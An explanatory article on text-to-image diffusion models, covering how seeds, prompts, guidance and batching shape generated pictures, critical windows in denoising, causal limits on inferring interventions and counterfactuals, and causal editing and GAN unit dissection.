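Suppose two runs differ slightly after the first step. If each of the next 50 steps enlarged the difference by 10 per cent, it would end up 117 times as large, while if each shrank it by 10 per cent, only about half a per cent of it would remain. In a real run, the difference can grow at some steps and shrink at others, and the same is true of different parts of the picture. A changed prompt also adds a new difference at every step.

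Differences can grow even when the prompt stays the same. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) generated pictures with fixed prompts and seeds, once alone and once in a batch, a group of requests that a graphics processor handles together. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Exact repeats gave identical pictures, so the differences between the single and batched pictures came from batching rather than chance.

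In the largest test of FLUX 3 Klein in a standard 16-bit number format, every picture changed, but all scored at least 0.989 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. With Qwen-Image-2.1 in the same format, a picture of slanted red and cream stripes turned into a crosshatch and scored 0.228. The same prompt scored 0.997 in another 16-bit format that rounds more finely. Guidance was off for Qwen-Image-2.1, so a rounding difference can become visible even without guidance.

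The stripes were among the most extreme cases in the study, and the researchers deliberately included fine patterns that make small changes visible. They compared finished pictures, so they could not separate how large the rounding differences were at first from how much they grew later. FLUX 3 Klein may have started with smaller rounding differences. Even so, anyone comparing two prompts with the same seed should also use the same batch size and the same type of processor.

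### Critical windows

Researchers can find out when a feature becomes fixed by adding noise to a finished picture and denoising it again. With a little noise, a picture of a brown cat comes back almost unchanged. With more noise, the cat may come back a different colour, and with even more, the picture may show something else. A critical window is a short stretch of denoising in which a feature, such as the cat's colour, becomes fixed.

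Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, tried this with 250 pictures of cars from Stable Diffusion 2.1, using 500 denoising steps and labelling the results with CLIP. When they increased the noise from step 480 to step 490, the share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25 per cent. The share that kept the car's size fell by 15 per cent between steps 470 and 490, and the share that kept its colour fell less sharply between 450 and 470. Denoising runs from step 500 down to zero, so the model seems to settle the background within about the first 20 steps and the colour after 30 to 50.

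They also tested 200 portraits of laboratory technicians, each generated in 100 steps. The share that kept the same apparent gender fell from over 80 per cent to about 50 per cent between steps 80 and 84. Each test used only one prompt, but such sharp drops are hard to explain if features form at a steady rate.

Li and Chen proved that critical windows exist in a simplified setting where the denoiser is perfect and the images form separate groups, each distributed as a single compact peak (strictly, a strongly log-concave distribution). The position of a window depends mainly on the logarithm of the distance between groups, so the model settles large differences before small ones. With suitably nested groups, such as brown cats within cats within animals, it settles the broadest category first and then the narrower ones. The proof doesn't cover features that vary continuously, such as color.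 An orange car should turn red or yellow at a lower noise level than it turns purple.

Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, removed the assumption about the shape of the groups. Their theorem uses total variation, a measure of difference that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a certain amount of noise makes brown cats almost indistinguishable from cats in general, with a total variation of at most ε. Suppose it also leaves cats clearly distinct from everything else, with a total variation of at least 1 − ε². If we add that much noise to pictures of brown cats and denoise them, the distribution of the results differs from that of cats in general by at most

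ε · (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the total probability of all other pictures divided by that of cats. The proof is short. Denoising can't restore a difference that the noise has erased, so brown cats come back as cats of any colour. But the noisy picture still carries enough information to identify it as a cat, so the denoiser gives little weight to anything else.

The theorem does not guarantee that any noise level meets both conditions, and it is weak for rare groups. If cats make up 1 per cent of all pictures and ε is 0.1, the limit is 7.1, which rules out nothing because total variation never exceeds 1. Li, Karan and Chen ran their own experiments on language models, cutting off the end of an answer and letting the model finish it again. On a set of maths problems, 42.2 per cent of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B had a point where the chance of reaching the same result jumped by more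 than 50 percentage points. For images, they rely on earlier experiments such as those with the cars.

### Two groups of images

A small example connects critical windows to the effect of a word. Suppose each image is a single number, and the images form two equally common groups centred on −20 and +20, each with a standard deviation of 1. Noising an image x for time t gives

z = e⁻ᵗx + √(1 − e⁻²ᵗ) ε

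where ε is random noise, as in training. This moves the centres of the groups to ±20e⁻ᵗ and leaves their spread at 1. The table shows what happens when we noise an image for time t and then denoise it perfectly:

| Noising time t | Centres of the groups | Images that return in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.4 | Almost none |
| 2 | ±2.7 | 0.5% |
| 3 | ±1.0 | 23% |
| 4 | ±0.4 | 44% |
| 5 | ±0.1 | 49% |

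Generation runs from the bottom of the table to the top. At t = 5, the groups overlap almost completely and the outcome is almost undecided, while at t = 2 it is nearly certain. The choice happens around when each centre's distance from zero equals the spread, so 20e⁻ᵗ = 1 and t = ln 20, or about 3. For groups at ±200, it would happen near t = ln 200, or about 5.3. Li, Karan and Chen show that the width of the window stays the same however far apart the groups are.

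Now suppose that adding a word to the prompt raises the probability of the +20 group from 50 to 60 per cent. If p is that probability, the logarithm of the odds that a noisy image z belongs to the +20 group is

ln[p/(1 − p)] + 40e⁻ᵗz

The word raises the first term from 0 to 0.4 at every noise level. At t = 3, the second term is about 2 for an image at z = 1, so the word can still make a difference. At t = 1, the second term has a magnitude of about 108 for an image near its group's centre, so the word makes almost no difference.

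With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the result for a given prompt. In one dimension, the paths from noise to image can't cross, so the seeds keep their order. Without the word, the lower half of the seeds end up near −20 and the upper half near +20. With the word, only the lowest 40 per cent end up near −20. The next 10 per cent switch from the lower group to the upper and move by about 37 units, while the other 90 per cent move by about 0.3 on average. The average move across all seeds is 4 units, which doesn't describe any of them well.

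The word carries only 0.03 bits of information about the image, yet for one seed in ten it changes the image completely. This may partly explain why conditional mutual information correlated only weakly with the effect of removing a word from a caption.

The example also shows that the same process can amplify one small difference much more than another. Without the word, starting values of −0.01 and 0.01 lead to images about 35 units apart, because they lie on opposite sides of the boundary. Starting values of 1.00 and 1.02 lead to images only 0.03 apart.

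If a word shifts one choice by 10 percentage points, at least 10 per cent of seeds must switch. In a real image space the share could be higher, because some seeds might also switch in the opposite direction. A picture also involves many choices. If a word shifted ten independent choices by 10 percentage points each, about 65 per cent of seeds would switch on at least one of them.

### Deterministic and random sampling

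Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the starting noise a seed produces doesn't determine the image by itself. Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, plotted deterministic and random sampling for a mixture of two groups. The starting noise determined the group with the deterministic sampler, but with the random sampler they used, either group remained possible until the critical window.

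If an experiment fixes only the starting noise and lets later noise vary, a single pair of pictures can't reveal the effect of changing a word. In the two-group example, two such runs with the same prompt end up in different groups about half the time. A run with the word and a run without it also differ about half the time, even though the word makes one group more likely. If we fix all the later noise as well, adding the word switches exactly 10 per cent of runs to the other group, as with deterministic sampling.

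### Guidance and sensitive seeds

Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's estimates with and without the prompt. In the two-group example, suppose the model gives each group a probability of 50 per cent without the prompt, and gives +20 a probability of 60 per cent with it. With a guidance strength of w = 4 and deterministic sampling, about 88 per cent of seeds end up near +20, so the word switches about 38 per cent of seeds, compared with 10 per cent without guidance.

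For any one seed, the image changes abruptly as guidance increases. A seed at the 30th percentile leads to an image near −20 without guidance and near +20 at w = 4. Between those settings is a threshold near which a slight increase in guidance replaces the whole image. Well below or above the threshold, the same increase does very little. The effect over all seeds isn't proportional to guidance either, because at most half of them can switch.

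How well a real model follows the prompt also varies from seed to seed. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises produce pictures that fit the prompt under weak guidance, while others produce pictures that drift away from it even under strong guidance. The theorems on critical windows don't directly cover guided sampling, because they assume a sampler that correctly reverses the noising process for some distribution. Ho and Salimans pointed out that a guided estimate need not correspond to any distribution.

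In *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (July 2026), Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues examined how prompts and seeds interact under strong guidance (equivalent to w = 6 in the formula used here). They generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, ran the process backwards to recover the starting noise, and then generated each picture again. People use this reversal, called inversion, to edit existing pictures. The researchers measured how closely each new picture matched the original in decibels (dB), where a higher figure means a closer copy.

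In a test of 700 prompts with the same ten seeds, scores ranged from 6 dB, a severe failure, to 70 dB, a nearly perfect copy. Some prompts worked with most seeds, some failed with most, and others varied with the seed. Differences between prompts explained 38.9 per cent of the variation in scores, and differences between seeds only 0.56 per cent. No seed was good or bad for prompts in general, so the score often depended on the particular combination of prompt and seed.

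The researchers then added up how far guidance pushed each run away from its unprompted course. Prompts with a larger total push had worse copies on average (a correlation of −0.69), but the total could not explain why the same prompt worked with one seed and failed with another. For "a plant against a wall", two seeds had almost equal totals of 22.26 and 22.14, yet one copy scored 8.6 dB and the other 64.5 dB.

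Zeng and colleagues also reworded three prompts in ten ways each, and the effect depended on the subject. For a cat on a wooden table, the average score ranged from 30.3 to 54.3 dB. "A cat seated on the surface of a wooden table" scored highest and "a cat positioned on top of a brown wooden table" lowest, though the second phrase also adds a colour. Rewording hardly helped with a squirrel on a fence (12.8 to 17.1 dB) or Hokusai's print *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* (7.7 to 12.8 dB).

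These scores measure how well the reversal works, not how much an edit changes a picture. The backward method solves an equation at each step by repeated guesses, which can fail if small changes in the noisy image sharply change the guided estimate. Failure is therefore indirect evidence that the path to the image is sensitive to small changes. In another test, the researchers lowered guidance only at the steps where the guesses did not settle. The edited pictures matched their originals more closely (22.3 dB) than those from an existing method that kept guidance high throughout (20.9 dB).

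### When does the prompt matter most?

Most measurements suggest that the prompt affects a picture's layout in about the first fifth of the generation process. In *CAST*, Yu and Lu (2026) had models estimate the finished picture at every step and used CLIP to measure how well each estimate fitted the prompt. The score rose steeply at first, then began to level off 11 per cent of the way through for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent for FLUX.2-dev. By then, the estimates showed the main layout.

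*Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) looked at activations inside Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 and found that the layout and outlines of large objects were stable after 20 to 30 per cent of the denoising process. *ELROND* (2026) found that the text had the most influence in the noisiest steps, which come first.

A more direct way to test when a picture takes shape is to change the prompt for only part of the run. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) did this with number words in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SDXL and FLUX.2 klein. They swapped one number for another during five of 40 steps, or six of 50 in FLUX.2 klein, and used the original prompt for the rest. For requests of up to eight objects, the count moved towards the new number only when the swap came in the first few steps.

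*Enhancing Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformer via Split-Text Conditioning* (2025) reports that objects generally emerge first, then the relations between them, then their attributes. The timing shifts with the prompt, the resolution and the seed, so pictures don't all become fixed at the same step.

Yue and Vance ran their models for 28 to 50 steps, so their timings may not apply to models that need only a few. A model that turns noise into an image in a single pass has no intermediate steps in which a difference could grow, and Li, Karan and Chen exclude such models from their theory. Such a model can still have sharp boundaries between seeds, because if it has to turn some starting noises into images near −20 and others into images near +20, its output must change steeply somewhere in between.

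### When does an edit stay local?

Many one-word changes do leave most of a picture in place, which may seem to contradict all this. Yue and Vance measured how much survives in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They asked for photos of 64 types of object, changed one thing at a time and compared the pictures as small greyscale thumbnails, where a correlation of 1 means the same layout. They also counted the objects with a detection model. The last two columns give the typical factor by which the count changed, after adding one to every count so that zeros could be included:

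| What changed | Layout correlation | Count, 2 to 8 requested | Count, 12 to 30 requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number requested | 0.70 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| "Twelve" to "12", for example | 0.76 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| "Photo" to "photograph" | – | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Only the fine detail of the starting noise | 0.74 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| The seed | 0.10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

When the prompt asked for 12 or more objects, changing the number kept most of the layout, while changing the seed kept almost none. But for large groups, writing "photograph" instead of "photo" changed the number of objects drawn nearly as much as a new seed did. Changing the requested number didn't shift the count in a consistent direction. In pairs where the counts differed, the larger request gave more objects only about half the time. An edit can therefore preserve the composition and still change details throughout the picture, including details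 unrelated to the new word. FLUX.2 klein and Qwen-Image followed large numbers better, at least loosely up to 25.

The coarse part of the starting noise seems to hold the layout in place. Yue and Vance kept the patterns in the noise larger than about an eighth of the image and replaced the rest, which made up 98 per cent of the noise's variance. The layout still survived as well as it did under a new number.

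Other studies found that the seed strongly influences layout. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025), changing one style word while keeping the seed gave a median squared difference between latents of about 0.25, compared with about 1 for a new seed with the same words. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a lion and a cat drawn from the same noise often share broad visual features, such as pose and composition.

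Changing one word can alter an image substantially even when the seed stays the same. In Hertz and colleagues' example, changing "lemon" to "pumpkin" gave a cake of a completely different shape. Yue and Vance tested only prompts with one type of object, and they changed the number of objects but not the type. Comparing thumbnails can also miss a change in an object's identity. Their results support the claim that changing the number has a local effect, but not that every replacement of a noun does.

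The two-group example suggests that we can expect a local change when the starting noise lies far from any boundary between very different layouts, because a modest push won't move it across. An edit is also more likely to stay local if it concerns a feature that the model settles late. In the car experiment, the colour could still change after the model had apparently fixed the background and size, so a word that affected only the colour would have disturbed little else. Strong guidance makes a local response less likely because it enlarges the push.

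An editor can also make a change more local by starting it at a later step. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) changed the lettering in pictures by intervening on a few attention layers, and found that starting later preserved more of the original picture. Hertz and colleagues got a similar result by holding the old attention maps fixed through the early steps. But a late change can't easily alter what the early steps have settled.

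## Do learned associations say what would happen if one thing were changed?

We usually can't work out what a change would do from associations alone, because different causes can produce the same associations. This matters when a picture is supposed to show what would happen in the world, or when someone wants to predict from the learned distribution how one particular picture will change. Anyone with a text-to-image model can still find out how it responds to a new prompt by running it.

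### Three questions about a moustache

In a large collection of face photographs, nearly everyone with a moustache is a man, so a moustache usually goes with a man's face. If moustaches were assigned at random, some women would have them too. And if we gave one particular woman a moustache, she should still look like the same woman, with the same eyes and hair.

These are observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged them in a hierarchy of seeing, doing and imagining. The answers to all the questions at one level determine the answers at lower levels, but generally not at higher ones.

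In *CausalGAN*, Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017) built a face generator that treats the first two questions differently. It is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. The researchers trained it on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with yes-or-no labels such as "male", "moustache" and "smiling". One part of the system produces a set of labels and another draws a face to match. The first part follows a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The researchers drew an arrow from "male" to "moustache", so the system chooses a value for "male" before it chooses one for "moustache".

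To condition on a moustache, the researchers generated labels as usual and kept only the sets with a moustache. The sample faces were all men. To intervene, they removed the graph's arrow into "moustache" and set that label to "yes" every time. This left the sex label at its usual frequency, 42 per cent male, and the samples included both men and women with moustaches. The 42 per cent follows from the graph and wasn't measured in the images, since the researchers show only a row of sample faces and don't count the sexes in a larger set.

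The women with moustaches are surprising because CelebA contains none, and the guarantee that the system draws the right faces assumes that every combination of labels occurs in the data. Kocaoglu and colleagues note that the system could still draw the missing combination when they did not train it for very long.

Smiling is a less extreme example. About 48 per cent of all the faces smile, compared with 76 per cent of those with a slightly open mouth. Setting the mouth label to "open" leaves the share of smiles at 48 per cent, because the arrow in the graph runs from smiling to the open mouth and not the other way.

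These answers depend on the direction of the arrows, which the data did not determine. The researchers also trained the label generator on a graph with an arrow between every pair of labels, and then on the same graph with every arrow reversed. Both versions matched the label frequencies almost perfectly. In the reversed graph, moustache influences sex, so setting "moustache" to "yes" would give only men.

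### Two causes that fit the same data

Two yes-or-no variables are enough to create the problem. Suppose half of all street photographs show both rain and open umbrellas, and the other half show neither. Either of these rules would produce that collection:

| | Rain causes umbrellas | Umbrellas cause rain |
|---|---|---|
| What a coin toss decides | Whether it rains | Whether umbrellas open |
| What copies the result | The umbrellas | The rain |
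| Photographs with both | 50% | 50% |
| Photographs with neither | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of rain if we open every umbrella | 50% | 100% |

More photographs can't help, because both rules predict the same ones. Opening an umbrella on a dry day would settle the question at once.

*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) extends this construction to any number of variables. One variable is a coin toss, and each of the others copies its parent in a tree. There are nⁿ⁻¹ possible trees with n variables, or a billion with ten, and they all produce the same data. Intervening on each variable in turn reveals the whole tree, because setting a variable to 0 also sets everything downstream of it to 0, while the rest still follow the coin toss.

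Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, in 2020. It applies to structural causal models, in which a rule computes each variable from its direct causes and random background factors. An intervention replaces one of these rules with a fixed value. For almost every such model, the observational distribution does not determine the answers to some questions about interventions, and even the results of all interventions do not determine the answers to some counterfactual questions. The exceptions have measure zero, as a single point does on a line. Under the theorem, observational data can still answer some causal questions.

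Using a more powerful neural network does not overcome this limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) builds structural causal models out of neural networks and proves that, for any causal model with finitely many discrete variables, some network version gives the right answers at all three levels. But other networks fit the observational data equally well and give different answers about interventions. A more expressive network can represent the true causes, but training it on observational data does not favor them over the alternatives.

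### Changing the world and changing the prompt

The theorem limits what we can infer about the system that produced the data. For a text-to-image model, that system includes the streets, the weather, the photographers and the caption writers. A model could learn every association between captions and photographs and still draw rain whenever someone asks for a dry street with open umbrellas.

The trained model is a separate system, and the theorem doesn't restrict experiments on it. Its inputs are the prompt and the starting noise, and its rules are the weights and the sampler. A user chooses the prompt independently of the noise, so the pictures that a prompt produces over many seeds show the result of intervening on the prompt. If it rains in 50 per cent of the pictures for one prompt and 90 per cent for another, switching from the first to the second raises the frequency of rain in the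 model's pictures by 40 percentage points, regardless of what causes rain in the real world.

Nobody can observe the same street at the same moment both with and without rain, but an experimenter can run a model on two prompts from the same seed and compare the pictures. The learned distributions alone don't determine the result, because they specify how often each prompt produces each picture, but not which pictures from the two prompts share a seed.

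### A coin on a table

Suppose two prompts ask for a coin on a wooden table and a coin on a marble table. In the training photographs, the coin shows heads half the time on either surface. Two generators could both reproduce this perfectly:

| Seed | Generator A, wood | Generator A, marble | Generator B, wood | Generator B, marble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Heads | Heads | Heads | Tails |
| Odd | Tails | Tails | Tails | Heads |

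With a fixed seed, changing "wooden" to "marble" never turns the coin over in generator A and always turns it over in generator B. The two generators still have identical distributions. Both show heads 50 per cent of the time for every prompt, so the word carries no information about the coin, and counting heads over many seeds would not reveal the difference between the generators.

*Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. Two causal models can agree on how often each outcome follows from its causes but differ in which background factors lead to which outcomes. A counterfactual answer is identifiable only if every model that fits the data gives that answer.

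Even the results of every possible intervention can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Emadi constructs systems of 20 variables in which 1,024 different sets of counterfactual answers fit the distributions from every possible way of setting the variables. Those distributions show how often each outcome occurs after a change, but not what would have happened in the same case without it.

### Why separate diffusion models can draw the same picture

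A diffusion model with a deterministic sampler is much more constrained than the generators in the coin example. The training distribution and the noise levels determine what a perfect denoiser does, and the denoiser determines the path from noise to picture. Two perfect models would therefore turn the same noise into the same picture. If the coin and the table occupy separate parts of the picture and vary independently, a perfect denoiser treats the coin's part identically for both prompts. The coin then shows the same side when the prompt changes, as in generator A, and a perfect model cannot behave like generator B.

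Real denoisers are imperfect, but small ones often produce matching pictures from the same noise. In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared seven diffusion models that differed in architecture and training method, all trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. They ran each model from the same 10,000 noise samples and used a copy-detection network to judge whether two pictures matched. Even the least similar pair of models produced matching pictures for about 70 per cent of the samples. GANs and variational autoencoders, two other types of image generator, were not this consistent.

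The researchers also generated a training set with one diffusion model and used it to train a second. When the two models started from the same noise, their pictures matched 80 per cent of the time. Different models that take a class label, such as "plane", also made similar pictures when given the same noise and label. When one model was given the same noise with different labels, some of its pictures shared basic features such as colour, even though they showed different things.

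The evidence for text-to-image models is much weaker. Zhang and colleagues tested four early versions of Stable Diffusion with one prompt, for an astronaut riding a horse, and 1,000 noise samples, using a looser standard for a match. Versions 1.3 and 1.4 matched 63 per cent of the time, but versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 matched less than 21 per cent of the time. The versions also aren't independent, because the developers made 1.2 by continuing to train 1.1, and made 1.3 and 1.4 from 1.2. An experiment with one seed in one text-to-image model is therefore weak evidence about what the same seed will do in another.

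Some pictures from versions 1.3 and 1.4 were mirror images of each other. The researchers suspect that random alterations to the training pictures caused this. If left-facing and right-facing horses are about equally common, a slight change in the denoiser could switch which one a seed near the boundary between them produces.

In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) investigated why the agreement occurs. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two non-overlapping sets of 30,000 small face photographs. The models generated similar faces when they started from the same noise. These faces were closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs, so memorisation does not explain the similarity.

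A formula with no neural network reproduced much of the agreement. It uses only the average picture μ and the covariance Σ, which records how strongly each pair of pixels varies together:

image = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + σ²I)^−½ (noise − μ)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the starting noise and I is the identity matrix. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same average and covariance, so the formula gives nearly the same picture for both. When the researchers split the photographs so that these statistics differed, the trained models agreed much less. The formula explains only part of the agreement, because the correlation between how close a picture was to the formula's prediction and how well the models agreed on it was 0.24.

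The formula also gives a "same picture, but" answer in a simple case. Suppose each picture is a single number, its brightness, and the starting noise is very strong. The formula then becomes almost exactly

brightness = average + standard deviation × (noise/σ)

Suppose daytime pictures have an average brightness of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and night-time pictures have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A seed that gives a brightness of 0.8 by day, one standard deviation above average, gives 0.25 at night, which is also one standard deviation above average.

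That answer is definite and reproducible, but it could be wrong about a real place. An open field without street lamps might be brighter than average by day and darker than average at night. Separate collections of day and night photographs can't show this, however large they are. We would need photographs of the same places at both times, or to know what lights them. Adding and removing noise picks out one of the possible pairings of day and night scenes, regardless of how the scenes came about.

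Fine details are also less reproducible than overall structure. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime* (2025), researchers trained two U-Nets on separate sets of 100,000 celebrity faces. The models agreed on the overall structure of a face but diverged when little noise was left to remove. Models trained on 10,000 faces or fewer diverged more at every noise level.

### Features that change together

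Editing a real photograph of a person often starts with inversion, which uses a caption to recover the picture's starting noise. In causal terms, this is abduction, which infers background factors from what we observe. The next two steps are action, which changes the caption, and prediction, which generates the new picture. The recovered noise has to represent everything about the person that the caption leaves out.

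*Causal-Adapter* (2026) tested an editing method of this kind on faces, using Stable Diffusion. With one description of the original photograph, "aged" made the face look older but "old" didn't. With another description, only "old" worked. One edit to "old" added glasses and another did not. Changing a woman's description to "man" also gave different features depending on how the original description was worded. These examples come from a few photographs, so they don't show how often each side effect occurs.

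The researchers then built an adapter, a small trainable network attached to a frozen Stable Diffusion model. Its inputs are numbers for attributes such as age, gender, beard and baldness. In the simplest version, adding a beard to a woman also made her features more masculine, and making someone bald could change their age or skin colour. A later version added the attributes to the vectors for separate tokens and trained those vectors to stay distinct. In the published example, this version gave the woman a beard and changed the rest of her face less.

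A comparison with other editors suggests that the problem remained. The researchers edited a subset of CelebA with *Causal-Adapter* and three general image editors. They then used trained classifiers to check whether each picture had the intended attributes. An edit to the beard should leave gender and age alone, and so should an edit to baldness:

| Editor | Gender correct after age edit | Gender correct after beard edit | Age correct after beard edit | Age correct after baldness edit |
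|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-Adapter | 100% | 48% | 98% | 70% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 84% | 36% | 84% | 56% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 98% | 44% | 78% | 60% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 98% | 50% | 92% | 66% |

With all four editors, the classifier misclassified gender in at least half of the pictures after a beard edit. Age edits hardly affected gender with three of the editors. The classifier was also less accurate about age after baldness edits than after beard edits. These results are more direct evidence of linked changes than the overlaps between gender words and occupations in *DiffusionPID*, because the researchers changed one attribute and checked the others.

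However, the gender classifier learned from the same kind of photographs, in which beards almost always belong to men. It may classify any bearded face as male, even if the rest of the woman's face has not changed. The figures therefore combine side effects of the edit with the classifier's associations. Human judgements of the same pictures would help to separate the two.

In *LINA*, Yu and Lu (2025) studied a different kind of association, between an object and its physical effects. They used 287 prompts, such as one for a red ball on a small mirror, to generate 28,700 pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and a version of FLUX.1. The things named in the prompt were correct in 94.3 per cent of cases, compared with 80.4 per cent for effects that the prompt only implied, such as reflections.

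Yu and Lu then masked the reflection, left the ball visible and had the model redraw the missing part. It succeeded 81.1 per cent of the time, hardly better than before. They infer that the model draws the effect from the prompt and makes little use of the visible cause. But the prompt already specifies a red ball, so the model could score about the same whether or not it uses the visible one. When given the visible cause without a prompt, the model drew the right effect only 2.2 per cent of the time. This supports their inference more strongly, although models trained mainly with captions may do badly at any task without one.

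Reflections can depend more on relation words such as "on" than on the words for the objects, which a user might not expect. When researchers replaced the vectors for relation words with vectors from an empty prompt, the success rate for physical effects such as reflections fell from 80.4 to 5.2 per cent, though the named objects were still correct 91.8 per cent of the time. When they instead replaced the vectors for objects and their attributes, only 3.1 per cent of the pictures had the right objects, but 92.5 per cent still had the physical effect. Someone who removes "on" to loosen the arrangement of the ball and mirror may therefore lose the reflection too.

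### Adding causal knowledge

The limits in the causal hierarchy theorem apply when we have only data, and knowing the causal graph can remove many of them. Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that takes observational data and a causal graph, checks whether together they determine the effect of an intervention, and estimates the effect if they do. In the umbrella example, the arrow from rain to umbrellas is enough to eliminate the second rule.

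Emadi states conditions under which a known graph determines almost everything about interventions, however many variables there are. The background factors must be independent, and every combination of values must be possible. CelebA fails the second condition because it has no women with moustaches. If hidden factors influence several variables at once, the amount left undetermined can grow with the number of variables, even when the graph is known.

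*Causal-Adapter* tested the value of a graph on artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The light and the pendulum are independent, and together they determine the shadow. The researchers moved the light and measured the average error in all four attributes:

| Graph | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
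| Incorrect | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the light also tended to move the pendulum. Both the correct graph and the incorrect one, which still had much of the structure right, greatly reduced that error. Having the right arrows helped most clearly with the shadow's length, where the error halved.

The researchers wanted to enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, by a chosen amount in brain scans. Methods that changed only the prompt could not do this gradually, even at different guidance strengths. The adapter, which takes the volume as a number, did this with an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.04 for the best earlier method in the comparison and 0.22 for a GAN.

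The correct graph helped less consistently here. When the researchers changed brain volume, the error in that volume was 0.090 with the correct graph, 0.142 without a graph, and 0.145 with an incorrect one. The error in the ventricles was about 0.03 in all three cases. When they changed the person's sex, the incorrect graph gave the lowest error in brain volume, 0.030 compared with 0.110 for both the correct graph and no graph. These results are stronger evidence for using numerical controls than for using any particular graph.

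A graph also doesn't determine what one particular person would look like. The researchers acknowledge that the counterfactual may not be identifiable, so they instead make an edit, undo it and compare the result with the original. For glasses, the average difference was 0.049, compared with 0.185 for an earlier method. A small difference shows that the process loses little information, but not that the edited picture was right. Both coin generators would pass this test perfectly, because changing "marble" back to "wooden" restores the original picture in each.

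Experiments can provide information that a graph does not. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with networks that classify pictures. Each picture contained three handwritten digits, and the colour of the ink always matched the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the researchers changed one digit so that its colour and shape no longer agreed, 26 per cent of the networks' answers differed from answers based on shape. Answers based only on colour would have differed from them at the same rate.

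To find out what a network relied on, the researchers listed candidate explanations and chose an edit to the picture for which these predicted different results. They ran the edit, discarded the candidates that had predicted the wrong result, and repeated this until the rest all predicted the same result for every permitted edit. This took an average of 13.6 edits per picture. If the true explanation was on the original list, the remaining candidates also correctly predict the results of the permitted edits that nobody ran.

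The same approach could work for a text-to-image model, since each prompt intervention takes only one run. Listing the candidates would be harder, because they would have to describe how words, seeds and every relevant part of a picture interact. Even with the digits, a missing candidate could invalidate the result without warning. Some networks bypassed an internal unit that every candidate relied on, so predictions about changes to that unit could be wrong. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69 per cent of these faulty guarantees.

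## What happens when a model is changed on the inside?

Researchers can make an image model add, move or restyle an object by changing the model's activations, but a change that works in one part of the picture or at one denoising step can fail in another part or at another step. Changing the weights often damages concepts that the editor wanted to keep. In a comparison of six ways to erase a concept from Stable Diffusion, the model's accuracy on other concepts fell from about 92 per cent to between 53 and 67 per cent.

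### Switching units on and off

Before diffusion models became common, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, looked for objects inside GANs that each drew one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. These generators took no prompt and turned a random vector into a picture in a single pass. Each layer produced a stack of small grids of numbers, which the researchers called units. The layers they studied most closely each had 512 units.

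The researchers matched units with objects by enlarging each unit's grid to the size of the picture, keeping the positions above a threshold and measuring their overlap with objects outlined by a separate network. One unit in a dining-room generator overlapped with tables by 34 per cent, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. That layer had 31 units that matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, units that matched objects were most common in the middle layers, while units in later layers matched edges, colours and materials.

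A unit can match trees without helping to produce them, just as an attention map can cover an object that the word did not shape. The researchers therefore forced sets of units to zero, or to a fixed high value, and calculated the average causal effect:

δ(U → c) = E[s_c(x_on)] − E[s_c(x_off)]

Here U is the set of units and c is a type of object. The function s_c is 1 wherever the outlining network finds that object and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over pictures and positions. If trees cover 12 per cent of positions with the units forced on and 2 per cent with them off, the effect is 10 percentage points. To compare rare objects with common ones, the researchers divided this effect by the area the object normally covers. If trees normally cover 5 per cent, the result is 2.

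Objects usually depended on several units, and there are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, too many to test. The researchers therefore gave every unit an adjustable strength between 0 and 1 and optimised the strengths for the largest combined effect.

In generated images of conference rooms, switching off 20 units erased most of the people. Other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows were also much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers hypothesize that a generator can hardly leave out objects that define a scene. A conference room nearly always has chairs, and a bedroom nearly always has a window.

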